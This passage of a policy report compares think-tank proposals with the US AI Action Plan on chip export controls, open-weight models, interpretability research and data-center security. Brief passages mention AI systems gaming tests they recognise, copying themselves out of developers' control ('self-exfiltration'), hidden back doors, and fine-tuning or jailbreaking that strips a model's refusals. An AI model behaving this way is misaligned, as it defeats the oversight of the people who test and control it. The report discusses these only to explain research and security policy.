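| More money for BIS, including license fees | IFP | Nothing | Dropped |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | IFP and IAPS | Nothing | Dropped |
| Private lawsuits against violators | IFP | Nothing | Dropped |
| Intelligence on smuggling for BIS | IAPS | New effort by Commerce and intelligence officials | Adopted |
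| Joint task force of five agencies, led by BIS | IAPS | The same effort, without the Justice, State and Homeland Security departments | Weakened |
| Reports by cloud providers on Chinese customers | IAPS | Nothing | Dropped |
| Clearer criteria in the AI diffusion rule | IAPS | Nothing, after Commerce abandoned the rule | Contradicted |

The plan dropped requests for license fees, private lawsuits and a reward fund financed by fines, but that is weak evidence of what its drafters thought of them. All three need an act of Congress, and the plan leaves out legislative priorities. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner had also introduced a bill for such a reward program, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025, before the plan appeared.

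### Enforcement against Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, suggests that a lack of money was not the only problem. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story in Newsday, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China and that Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to the company's former head. The deals reportedly totaled $12 billion. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. The plan had called for closer monitoring of such countries sixteen months earlier.

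In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A larger budget or a reward for informers would not have helped prevent a delay caused by that concern.

The licenses raise similar doubts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. IAPS had wanted "a revitalized BIS" to lead the government's work on chip smuggling. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing its next major rule.

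### Renting chips instead of buying them

The 16 November 2026 rule addressed Chinese companies renting chips abroad, a subject the plan had left out. IAPS had asked the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report their sales to Chinese entities, including transaction details and how they verified customers.

The new rule requires a license instead of a report. It applies when someone knowingly ships advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out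 at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

The rule is stricter than IAPS's proposal for large customers but looser for small ones. A Chinese company that rents 500 chips needs no license, and Commerce won't get the general picture of the market that regular reports would have given it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the text of the rule, also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Officials will have to work out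 whether a company that rents thousands of chips for recommendations also uses them to train language models.

### The end of the diffusion rule

The same document formally abolished the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could get practically none, and every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips over three years, with exceptions for approved companies.

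IAPS wanted to keep the tiered system but revise it. It proposed clear criteria for joining the top tier, such as better enforcement of export controls, to give governments a reason to act against smuggling in their own countries. Chip companies and several foreign governments wanted the rule eliminated. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The plan, published two months later, mentions neither the rule nor a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster, companies then spent eighteen months unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

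The November 2026 rule restores a little of what IAPS intended. It requires licenses for the five high-risk countries, and governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American system. These measures are all penalties, and the summary of the rule lists no steps that a country such as Malaysia could take to get off the list.

### Controls on chipmaking parts

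The plan is stricter than the IFP and IAPS submissions on one point, because it has the Commerce Department develop new export controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted many complete machines, such as those that print circuits on silicon, but left many of their components unrestricted. A Chinese manufacturer that couldn't buy a foreign machine could still buy foreign parts and build its own.

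IFP did not raise the subject, and IAPS raised only a related concern about pirated chip design software, so the item must have reached the drafters some other way. The Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's CSET are plausible sources because both answered the request and study the chip supply chain. It could also have come from congressional offices or Commerce's own staff.

Such controls depend on other countries, because Japanese and European companies make many of the parts and could replace American suppliers. A separate chapter of the plan calls on allies not to "backfill", and threatens those that do with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. None of the main changes in the November 2026 rule concerns chipmaking equipment. A pending Senate bill would compel allies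 such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

### Deny the chips or sell them

The debate over all of these measures reflects a disagreement about how chip sales affect China. Those who want to deny China chips think computing power is the main constraint on Chinese developers. IFP quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. IAPS blamed DeepSeek's success on gaps in the 2022 controls and expected stricter ones to hurt more each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

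The other side wants Chinese developers to depend on American products. People who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and their money pays for Nvidia's research instead of Huawei's. Lutnick defended the July 2025 decision by saying that it aimed to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He has since argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. IFP argued for conditional controls partly because of the same worry.

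The plan also makes the dependence argument, but about friendly countries. Its export chapter promises American technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" so that rivals can't make allies dependent on their technology. The administration applied the same reasoning to China in its licensing decisions, although nothing in the plan's text supports this.

Beijing's behavior is the best evidence against selling chips to China to create dependence. It discouraged purchases of the H20, then held back most H200 imports, because it wanted to rely less on American technology. Defenders of sales can argue that Washington's ban in April 2025 taught China not to trust American suppliers, and that steadier access might have worked. The timing supports them, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before the ban. Beijing's restrictions also weaken the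 case for denial, since an American ban adds little when China is already rejecting the chips. A ban would matter more if Beijing changed its mind, which Chinese internet companies have good reason to want because they are short of computing power.

Congress may want a larger role in these decisions. House investigators privately questioned Huang and Nvidia's general counsel in early December 2026 about H200 and H20 shipments, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, expects more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). A bill before the Senate would let Congress review licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China.

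## Support for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Export controls can keep chips out of China, but they don't stop people there from downloading these models. Many organizations asked the government to help American developers release more of them, and the plan devotes a chapter to the idea and broadly supports it. But it includes neither the prizes nor the free hosting that the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed. It also sets no limit for models that could help with serious attacks, although IFP and several safety groups thought that some models should be kept from adversaries.

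### What openness gives users

A closed model runs on its developer's computers. Users send it requests over the internet, so the developer sees their data, sets the price and can withdraw the model at any time. Users of an open-weight model download the weights, a large file of numbers, and run the model wherever they like. A hospital can keep patient records inside its own network, and a startup can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on its own examples without showing them to anyone.

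The Institute for Progress thought open-weight models suited governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which need control, and researchers, who need cheap, adaptable tools. It cited estimates that open-source software adds $8.8 trillion in value worldwide and that startups would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Those figures are for ordinary software, which usually costs little to run. A large AI model needs expensive chips even if its weights are free, so openness probably saves less.

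Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) adds the security argument that organizations can run open models on air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection. The company, which hosts open models for download, also wanted more attention to small, efficient models. One of its examples was its own OlympicCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model that outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on complex coding tasks.

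Open weights are not quite the same as open source. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret, so outsiders can use the model but can't fully study why it behaves as it does. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, joined the Apereo Foundation in asking for a common definition of open-source AI.

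### Why a release is hard to undo

The developer of a closed model can filter dangerous requests, ban a user, or fix a fault for every user at once. None of this works on a copy somebody has downloaded. A filter is usually a separate program, which that person can leave out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but that person can undo much of this by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies.

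The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, called the release of weights "an irreversible action" in an earlier government consultation. It also warned that a model that looks harmless at release may become more capable later, when nobody can withdraw it. People keep finding ways to get more out of finished models, through better prompts, fine-tuning, or software that lets the models use tools. A test before release therefore establishes only a minimum for what the model can do. Developers can get closer to the true limit by fine-tuning the model for misuse themselves and testing that version, but they can't anticipate every method.

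Closed models carry a similar risk because their weights could be stolen. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, points out in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) that good security lets a developer choose whether and when to publish its weights. The developer loses that choice if the weights are stolen.

The danger a release adds depends on what is already public. If a Chinese model of equal ability is available for download, an American developer that withholds its own gives up the benefits and prevents very little harm. This reasoning is strong for models of middling ability but fails for the most capable ones, because attackers can't get an equivalent elsewhere. The safety groups were worried about these most capable models.

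### Prizes, free hosting and diplomacy

According to the Open Source Initiative, IFP's database contains 156 recommendations on open-source AI from 123 organizations. Mozilla asked the government to use more open-source AI, and the venture capital firm a16z asked it to signal support. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI recommended promoting open innovation as a strategic advantage. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) also found support among private companies and academic research bodies.

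The R Street Institute mainly wanted the government to leave open developers alone. It argued that burdensome rules harm open systems more than closed ones, which is plausible because the publisher of an open model cannot monitor how everyone uses it. R Street also expected Chinese systems to fill any gap that American restrictions created.

In a second comment, the R Street Institute's cybersecurity team (2025) warned about foreign open-weight models with poor guardrails, citing jailbreaks and leaked chat histories after the release of DeepSeek's R1. A company can avoid that kind of leak by running R1 on its own machines, since its conversations then don't go to DeepSeek, but the model is still easy to jailbreak.

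IFP was more specific, and more skeptical about what policy could achieve. Most users can switch from one open model to another at very little cost, and foreign developers benefit from public goods such as open datasets as much as American ones do. In the month before IFP wrote, people had downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times from Hugging Face and DeepSeek's about 15 million times. Governments and large organizations switch less easily, because they evaluate and negotiate at length before choosing a supplier. IFP therefore wanted American models to be more reliable than their rivals and to be the first available for new uses. It made two proposals:

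- Federal agencies would run *prize competitions*, open only to Americans, under a 2010 law that already allows them. Some prizes would reward open models for scientific work such as drug discovery. Others would reward general-purpose models that were highly reliable, had no back doors and had little potential for misuse "even after open-sourcing".
- The government would offer *free hosting* for American open models on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program through which the National Science Foundation and private companies give researchers computing power, data and models.

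The prizes would have cost the government little if nobody won. IFP's example was the ARC Prize, which offers $1 million for the first open model with human-level abstract reasoning. But the general-purpose prize would have been very hard to award, because IFP wanted winners to provide "positive proof" that a model had no back doors. It wrote on the previous page that nobody had a reliable way to detect back doors, so in practice a winner would have had to solve that research problem.

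The hosting proposal addressed the cost of running a model, which remains even when the weights are free. A small laboratory that offers a specialized model online has to pay for chips all day, even if only a few people use the model. A shared service can run many such models on the same chips, so fewer sit idle. Free access would also have given people a reason to try an American model before a Chinese one.

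In its reaction to the plan, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) quotes its own request to reform government procurement to "promote adoption of open source AI" and reduce compliance burdens that favor large technology companies. FAI also wanted the United States to practice "open source diplomacy", in which other countries would build on American models because they were free to use.

According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security proposed removing the censorship from Chinese open models and releasing the modified versions. The proposal depends on being able to modify open models, which is also what worries the safety groups, since anyone who can remove a model's censorship can also remove its refusals.

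Support for NAIRR was broader. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) both wanted continued funding for it. Ai2 (2025), a nonprofit research institute that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights, asked more generally for investment in "a truly open ecosystem of innovation on American soil".

### An exception for dangerous models

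The submissions disagreed most sharply over export controls. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, asked the administration to help American companies compete "by avoiding export controls on open models". Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for export controls on the riskiest models and said "there should not be an open-source exception".

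The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted NIST to set red lines for deciding which models to control. NIST would consider whether a model could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or help terrorists build biological weapons, along with threat assessments from the intelligence agencies. FLI expected only a small category of models to qualify. It dismissed the terms of service that companies such as Meta attach to their open models, arguing that foreign agents have no reason to obey them, and cited a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama to develop a model for military use.

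Export controls on weights are much less selective than controls on chips. A chip company can sell to a buyer in Texas and refuse one in Shanghai, but both can download a file from a public website. For the models it covered, FLI's proposal would therefore amount to a ban on open release, and American startups and universities would lose access too. The AI Alliance's summary of its position has the opposite weakness, because it makes no exception for dangerous models.

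Other safety groups wanted tests or limits without addressing open models separately. Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) made independent national security audits of advanced AI its first priority. The group's earlier *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* was more direct, recommending that the government keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. MIRI's *Response to RFI* called for restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI. METR asked for NIST standards on how and when developers should measure capabilities such as weapons development and hacking.

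ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) went furthest, proposing licenses for training large models and for building applications on them. The application license was also meant to keep modified models within the safety rules. It would work for a company that sells a product, but a regulator would struggle to find someone who had downloaded a model and altered it at home.

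IFP's position was between the two camps. It wrote that models with "highly offense-favored capabilities", meaning ones that help attackers more than defenders, would need to be kept secure from adversaries, and that the government should support openness for the rest. Unlike FLI, which named an agency and gave criteria, IFP did not suggest who should decide which models fell into the first group, or how. IAPS made no separate request about open releases.

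### What the plan contains

The chapter "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", reproduced in AGORA, gives much the same reasons for supporting open models as the submissions do: startups can use them flexibly, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics can do rigorous experiments. The chapter adds that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It does not define open-source AI or distinguish it from open-weight AI. It mentions researchers' need for training data, although an open-weight release doesn't have to include any.

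On the main dispute, the chapter states that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government's job is to create a supportive environment. It then lists five actions.

The longest concerns a market for computing power. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a newsletter article published on the day of the plan, explains the problem. A startup or laboratory that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to sign up for two or three years. Suppose each chip rents for $2 an hour. A two-year contract then costs

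1,000 × 17,520 hours × $2 ≈ $35 million

A laboratory that needs the chips for only two months would use them for about 1,460 hours. If it could buy just those hours, it would pay about $2.9 million, or $5.8 million at double the price. The plan calls for several agencies to work with industry to help two kinds of market mature: spot markets, where buyers pay the current price for immediate use, and forward markets, where they fix a price now for later delivery. This could make a short training run affordable, but the plan does not specify what the agencies would do, and a market doesn't help a university that lacks even the $2.9 million.

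For two of the actions, which concern NAIRR, the government is to seek more computing power, models, data and software from technology companies for the pilot, and to "build the foundations" for a lean operation that can serve more researchers. The other two are a new national AI research strategy and meetings led by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

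| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to release open models | R Street Institute and AI Alliance | Decision left to the developer | Adopted |
| A permanent or better-funded NAIRR | AI Alliance, CDT and Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Foundations for lasting operations, no amount of money | Weakened |
| Prizes for American open models | Institute for Progress | Nothing | Dropped |
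| Free hosting on NAIRR | Institute for Progress | More resources for researchers, nothing on hosting their models | Dropped |
| Procurement that favors open models | Foundation for American Innovation | Benefits to government noted, no purchasing action in the chapter | Weakened |
| "Open source diplomacy" | Foundation for American Innovation | Geostrategic value noted, no diplomatic action in the chapter | Weakened |
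| Common definition of open-source AI | Open Source Initiative | Nothing | Dropped |
| Secrecy for models with strong attack capabilities | Institute for Progress | No condition on release | Dropped |
| Export controls on the riskiest models, open ones included | Future of Life Institute | Decision left to the developer | Contradicted |

Another chapter of the plan has CAISI test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, but the two chapters are not connected. If CAISI found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, nothing in the plan would stop the developer from publishing the weights. The word "fundamentally" may leave some room for exceptions, but the plan doesn't mention any.

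The omission drew immediate criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* compared the risks to nuclear proliferation. The institute, which had also submitted comments, warned that freely sharing powerful models with Chinese laboratories and military bodies could undermine the effort to restrict China's access to American AI. It called for an urgent national security discussion on the limits of openness. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because the spread of models is harder to stop: a file can be copied at almost no cost, whereas nuclear material is hard to produce and impossible to copy.

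### Where the chapter came from

R Street told the government that the Biden administration had supported open models and that both parties favored open source. This was closer to the truth than FAI's claim, four months later, that the plan reverses the Biden administration's "hostility" to open models. According to Interconnects, Biden's main order on AI barely addressed open models, except to group the largest, at a threshold of 10^26 training operations, with other models that needed testing before release. A later NTIA report was far more positive, though it had less power to set policy.

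In that report, NTIA suggested a way to manage the risk without restricting open releases. The best closed models tend to be ahead of the best open ones, so their abilities are a good guide to what open models will later be able to do. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of leading closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. If an audit showed that a closed model could find flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals would have some time to fix the flaws before an open model could find them. This depends on telling the people who have to prepare what the audits found. CAISI's tests of American models could serve this purpose, but the center does not publish the results.

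Open-weight models had support in both parties, so it is hard to credit any single submission for the chapter. FAI claimed only that the chapter "parallels" its recommendations, but even that overstated the similarity. It wrote that the plan recognizes open models as essential for critical infrastructure, an argument IFP had made, but the chapter doesn't mention this.

Interconnects offers a little more evidence of how the ideas may have reached the drafters. Its author helped write Ai2's comment and privately discussed the state of AI with White House staff. He found the chapter's reasons sound and thought its guidance on computing power suggested that OSTP understood the needs of researchers who train models. The meetings for small businesses surprised him despite these contacts, so that idea may have come from inside the government.

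He also thought the plan's approach was limited because NAIRR gives small amounts of computing power, data and credit to many researchers. This helps them study models but not build a leading one, which requires a large number of chips in one place. Few American companies have a commercial reason to assemble that many chips and then give the resulting model away. By his account, most startups working with open models in July 2025 used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models. The plan left release decisions to developers, so it could do little about this.

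### Money and releases since the plan

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, thirteen days after the plan came out. They were its first open language models since 2019. The plan can't have caused the release, since OpenAI had announced in March that it was working on an open model. Before publishing the weights, the company fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. This was the kind of test that MIRI's warning suggested was needed, but OpenAI did it voluntarily, set the threshold itself and judged its own result.

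Nine days later the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million, $75 million of it from the foundation, for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientific research. This is the closest the government came to what Ai2 had requested in March, and it pays for the kind of concentrated computing power that Interconnects described as missing. A grant of that size takes many months to review, so the foundation must have been considering it well before the plan was released.

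NAIRR's funding has been less secure. In late 2024, when NAIRR needed action by Congress, Interconnects described its financial future as unclear. The plan could not supply the money, but AI was one of the few fields with an increase in the National Science Foundation's proposed 2026 budget. In 2025 the foundation also invited proposals for an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service, which closely follows the plan's instruction.

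The government has also looked for hosting, though for a different purpose from IFP's. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that NIST was seeking companies that could run open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. With its own copy, CAISI can test a Chinese model without sending the questions to a Chinese company. The notice asked only which companies could do the work and did not offer a contract.

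### Limits on openness

Developers still have no common rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the release of advanced open models, found large differences in safety practices among developers and countries. It proposed tiers of release, with each model's openness based on a rigorous assessment of its risks. This resembles IFP's division between dangerous models and the rest, but adds intermediate tiers. The paper rejects both ideology and commercial pressure as reasons for choosing how open to make a model, but the Action Plan allows developers to act on either.

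The administration became more worried about AI's hacking abilities in 2026, and its June order is the closest it has come to a check on open releases. As the Federation of American Scientists explains, participating developers give the government early access to the models that officials judge most capable at cyberattacks. If a developer planned to publish the weights of such a model, early access would give the government its last chance to influence that decision. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the developer could publish anyway.

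The order does even less about foreign models, whose developers have no reason to give American officials early access. For example, CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 when anyone could already download it.

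## Research on understanding AI and the security of data centers

Even developers can't fully explain how their AI models work, and those that keep their weights private still have to stop spies from copying them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought companies were underinvesting in both problems. It asked the government to fund research on how models work, and to offer faster construction of data centers in exchange for stronger security inside them. The plan created a research program similar to the one IFP wanted. It also made data centers easier to build, but didn't require stronger security in return.

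### How researchers look inside a model

Interpretability research tries to recover the rules that a language model learns during training, which no programmer wrote down. Researchers record which parts of the network become active as the model processes an input, then look for patterns that match something a person would recognize, such as a city or a mistake in code.

Finding a pattern in a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. Suppose a model spots tanks in photographs, and one part of its network is often active when it reports a tank. That part might represent tanks, or it might represent snow, if most tanks in the training photographs stood in snow. A researcher can test this by switching the part off and running the photographs again. If the model then misses tanks everywhere, the part probably represents tanks. If it misses only the tanks in snow, the model was relying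 on the snow.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda from the Pentagon's research agency, begins with the problem that many current interpretability methods show only that some feature mattered, while military users need to know which mechanism caused a decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. IFP also hoped that interpretability would expose back doors and let scientists learn what models had discovered in their data.

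### Research that companies neglect

IFP argued that taxpayers should fund AI research even though companies already spend enormous sums on AI, because the kind of research matters as well as the amount. It said companies had made models far more capable without making them equally reliable or secure, because they were looking for commercial uses. Federal money had steered the early internet and genomics in useful directions, and IFP thought it could do the same for AI.

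Its first proposal was an interpretability project "comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project", which would systematically map how models process information. Defense and intelligence agencies would first describe the kinds of explanation they needed. The government would then offer prizes for parts of the problem, such as finding the network circuits that perform a particular task, and promise to buy methods that met set criteria. This would limit the government's losses if the research failed. But it would be difficult to judge which entries had succeeded. DARPA warns that automated explanations can be "fluent but unfaithful", so a convincing account of a model's reasoning could still be wrong.

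IFP also proposed a grand challenge in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Testing can rarely cover every case. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof covers every input, but the code can still be wrong if the specification omits a requirement, so IFP slightly overstated the case in calling verified code "bug-free".

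In early 2025 the main obstacle to formally verifying software was labor. IFP gave the example of seL4, a small operating system core that took five years to verify. IFP expected AI to do much of this work, and wanted the Defense Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund datasets that pair old code with specifications and proofs, ways to verify existing systems without rebuilding them, and trials in defense and critical infrastructure.

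The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a broader list of priorities instead of a few large projects, covering hardware, model cybersecurity, evaluation, the behavior of AI agents, and how models learn and reason. One item was preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. IAPS wanted OSTP to include critical security technologies in the government's annual research priorities and the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, and to work with funding agencies on roadmaps with milestones. It also wanted research centers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

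### DARPA's program

Under the plan, as reproduced in AGORA, DARPA would lead a technology program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, AI control (making systems reliably do what people intend), and adversarial robustness (keeping them working under deliberate attack). The forthcoming National AI R&D Strategic Plan is to prioritize the same three subjects.

IFP had suggested coordinating interpretability work through defense agencies, arguing that unreliable models were slowing military use of AI. The plan similarly has DARPA lead this work, for much the same reason. But DARPA was an obvious choice even without a submission, since it had run an explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021.

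DARPA and its partners named the program AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA published the research agenda in June, after talking to the people who wrote the plan, so the program probably reflects what they intended. Universities do the research and get access to powerful models and computing. This could help a great deal, because an academic who wants to study a closed model's internal workings otherwise depends on the company that owns it.

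The agenda also covers some problems missing from the plan's chapters on testing. It acknowledges that capable agents may learn to recognize a test and "game" it. One challenge is to build sandboxes, or closed environments, for agents that may not be trustworthy. This restores part of IAPS's request that the government study deception. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the program's website, DARPA later added a challenge on controlling automated research and a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns whether users can justify continuing to trust a system.

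Individual projects are small. In its request for information, DARPA expected several awards a year, each lasting up to a year and worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first round, not counting computing costs. If DARPA made ten awards a year at that cap, it would spend

10 × $1.5 million = $15 million a year

The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion over 13 years, or about $230 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. IFP was comparing ambition rather than budgets, but a professor with a 12-month award can't systematically map a frontier model.

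Each university may submit only one proposal per round, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. National laboratories can't take part, although IAPS had wanted research centers there. In August 2026 the program had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The program's web page on the second round, written before 23 October, listed the challenges but did not mention any awards.

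### Fast permits in return for security

IFP proposed Special Compute Zones, where the government would help developers build data center clusters of at least five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies that accepted this help would have to protect their models against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The government would choose sites such as federal land and retired coal plants, shorten environmental reviews, and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put important orders first, to get builders scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers.

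Offering federal help in exchange for strong security was meant to give companies that accepted the security rules an advantage. Suppose strong security delays a company's next model by three months, while federal help brings its data center into use a year sooner. A company that accepts the rules would end up nine months ahead of one that refuses if only companies that accept get the help, but three months behind if every company gets it.

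The bargain works only if companies need the help, because a developer with private land and its own power supply could refuse the conditions and build anyway. IFP also had no complete set of security rules to propose. It suggested existing federal standards, including those for defense contractors and for cloud services that hold sensitive government data, but acknowledged that these would not stop the most sophisticated attackers. Under its proposal, officials would therefore also help companies directly, for example by screening staff and trying to break into company systems to test their defenses.

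The plan includes much of what builders would have received. Agencies with large landholdings are to identify sites for data centers and their power plants. Agencies are also to create categorical exclusions, which exempt work from detailed review if it is a type that normally does little environmental harm. They are to borrow one another's exclusions where possible, as IFP had recommended. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) credited its own infrastructure director, Thomas Hochman, with many of the recommendations on permits and federal land that the plan reflects.

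The plan doesn't make any of this help conditional on protecting models from theft. The permitting chapter's security provision concerns equipment. It calls for builders to use American products for the computing stack and to keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of the power and telecommunications systems that support it. This makes it harder for a rival to plant a compromised component, a danger that IAPS had raised. It doesn't address stolen passwords or bribed employees, which could give a spy access even to a data center built entirely from American parts. Agencies that lease out federal land could still write stronger security terms into their leases, but the plan doesn't instruct them to.

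### Five levels of protection

Both think tanks described the security they wanted in terms of a scale from RAND, a nonprofit research organization. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive was a coauthor, explains that the report identifies 38 distinct routes of attack and estimates which attackers could use each one. The levels are roughly as follows:

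| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same states, when the target is a top priority |

The last two levels differ in how much effort a government is willing to put into one target. In a routine operation, its hackers might use the same tools they use on many other companies. For a top priority, they might develop new tools, recruit an employee, or tamper with a server before delivery.

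In March 2025 IFP wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL4, but expected that one could within a few years. Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on parts of SL4.

IFP asked the Defense Department to build and run a pilot cluster at SL4. Classified data centers already existed, but their designers had put secrecy ahead of speed and scale. An AI cluster needs thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, and nobody had shown how to secure one against a major state without slowing it down too much. The department could use the pilot for its own work and learn which security measures were practical.

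IAPS wanted NIST to write standards for model weights equivalent to SL4 and SL5, and to cover algorithms and training data as well. Writing a standard for a level that nobody has reached involves a lot of guesswork, and experience from the requested pilot would make it more realistic. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because, as RAND pointed out in a later report that extended the scale to algorithms, a company can keep its weights in one place, while its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

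### Security for government data centers

The plan's chapter on high-security data centers covers only military and intelligence use. Its goal is resistance to "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which corresponds to SL5 on RAND's scale. Although the chapter's title begins with "Build", neither of its two action items is to build a data center. One is for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to create technical standards with industry. The other is for agencies to make more use of classified computing.

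This chapter doesn't cover the commercial clusters where companies train their models, even though a spy could find the most valuable weights there. Under a different chapter, defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies are to work with CAISI and leading developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers and insiders. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* links the center's security work with those two companies to this instruction. The plan doesn't require companies to accept the help or reach any particular level of security.

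| Request | Made by | In the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large interpretability project | IFP | DARPA program with no stated size or budget | Weakened |
| Grand challenge in formal verification | IFP | Nothing | Dropped |
| Security technologies in the national research strategy | IAPS | Priority for interpretability, control and robustness | Weakened |
| Security research centers at national laboratories | IAPS | Nothing | Dropped |
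| Federal land and faster permits for data centers | IFP and FAI | Sites on federal land, new exclusions from review | Adopted |
| Protection against theft in return for that help | IFP | Nothing | Dropped |
| Pilot data center at SL4 | IFP | Standards for secure government data centers, no pilot | Weakened |
| Standards for model weights at SL4 and SL5 | IAPS | Standards for military and intelligence data centers, no levels named | Weakened |

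The label for the interpretability project is debatable. This report counts FAI's automated laboratories as adopted even without the money FAI requested. But size was central to IFP's interpretability proposal, which called for something more ambitious than existing grant programs.

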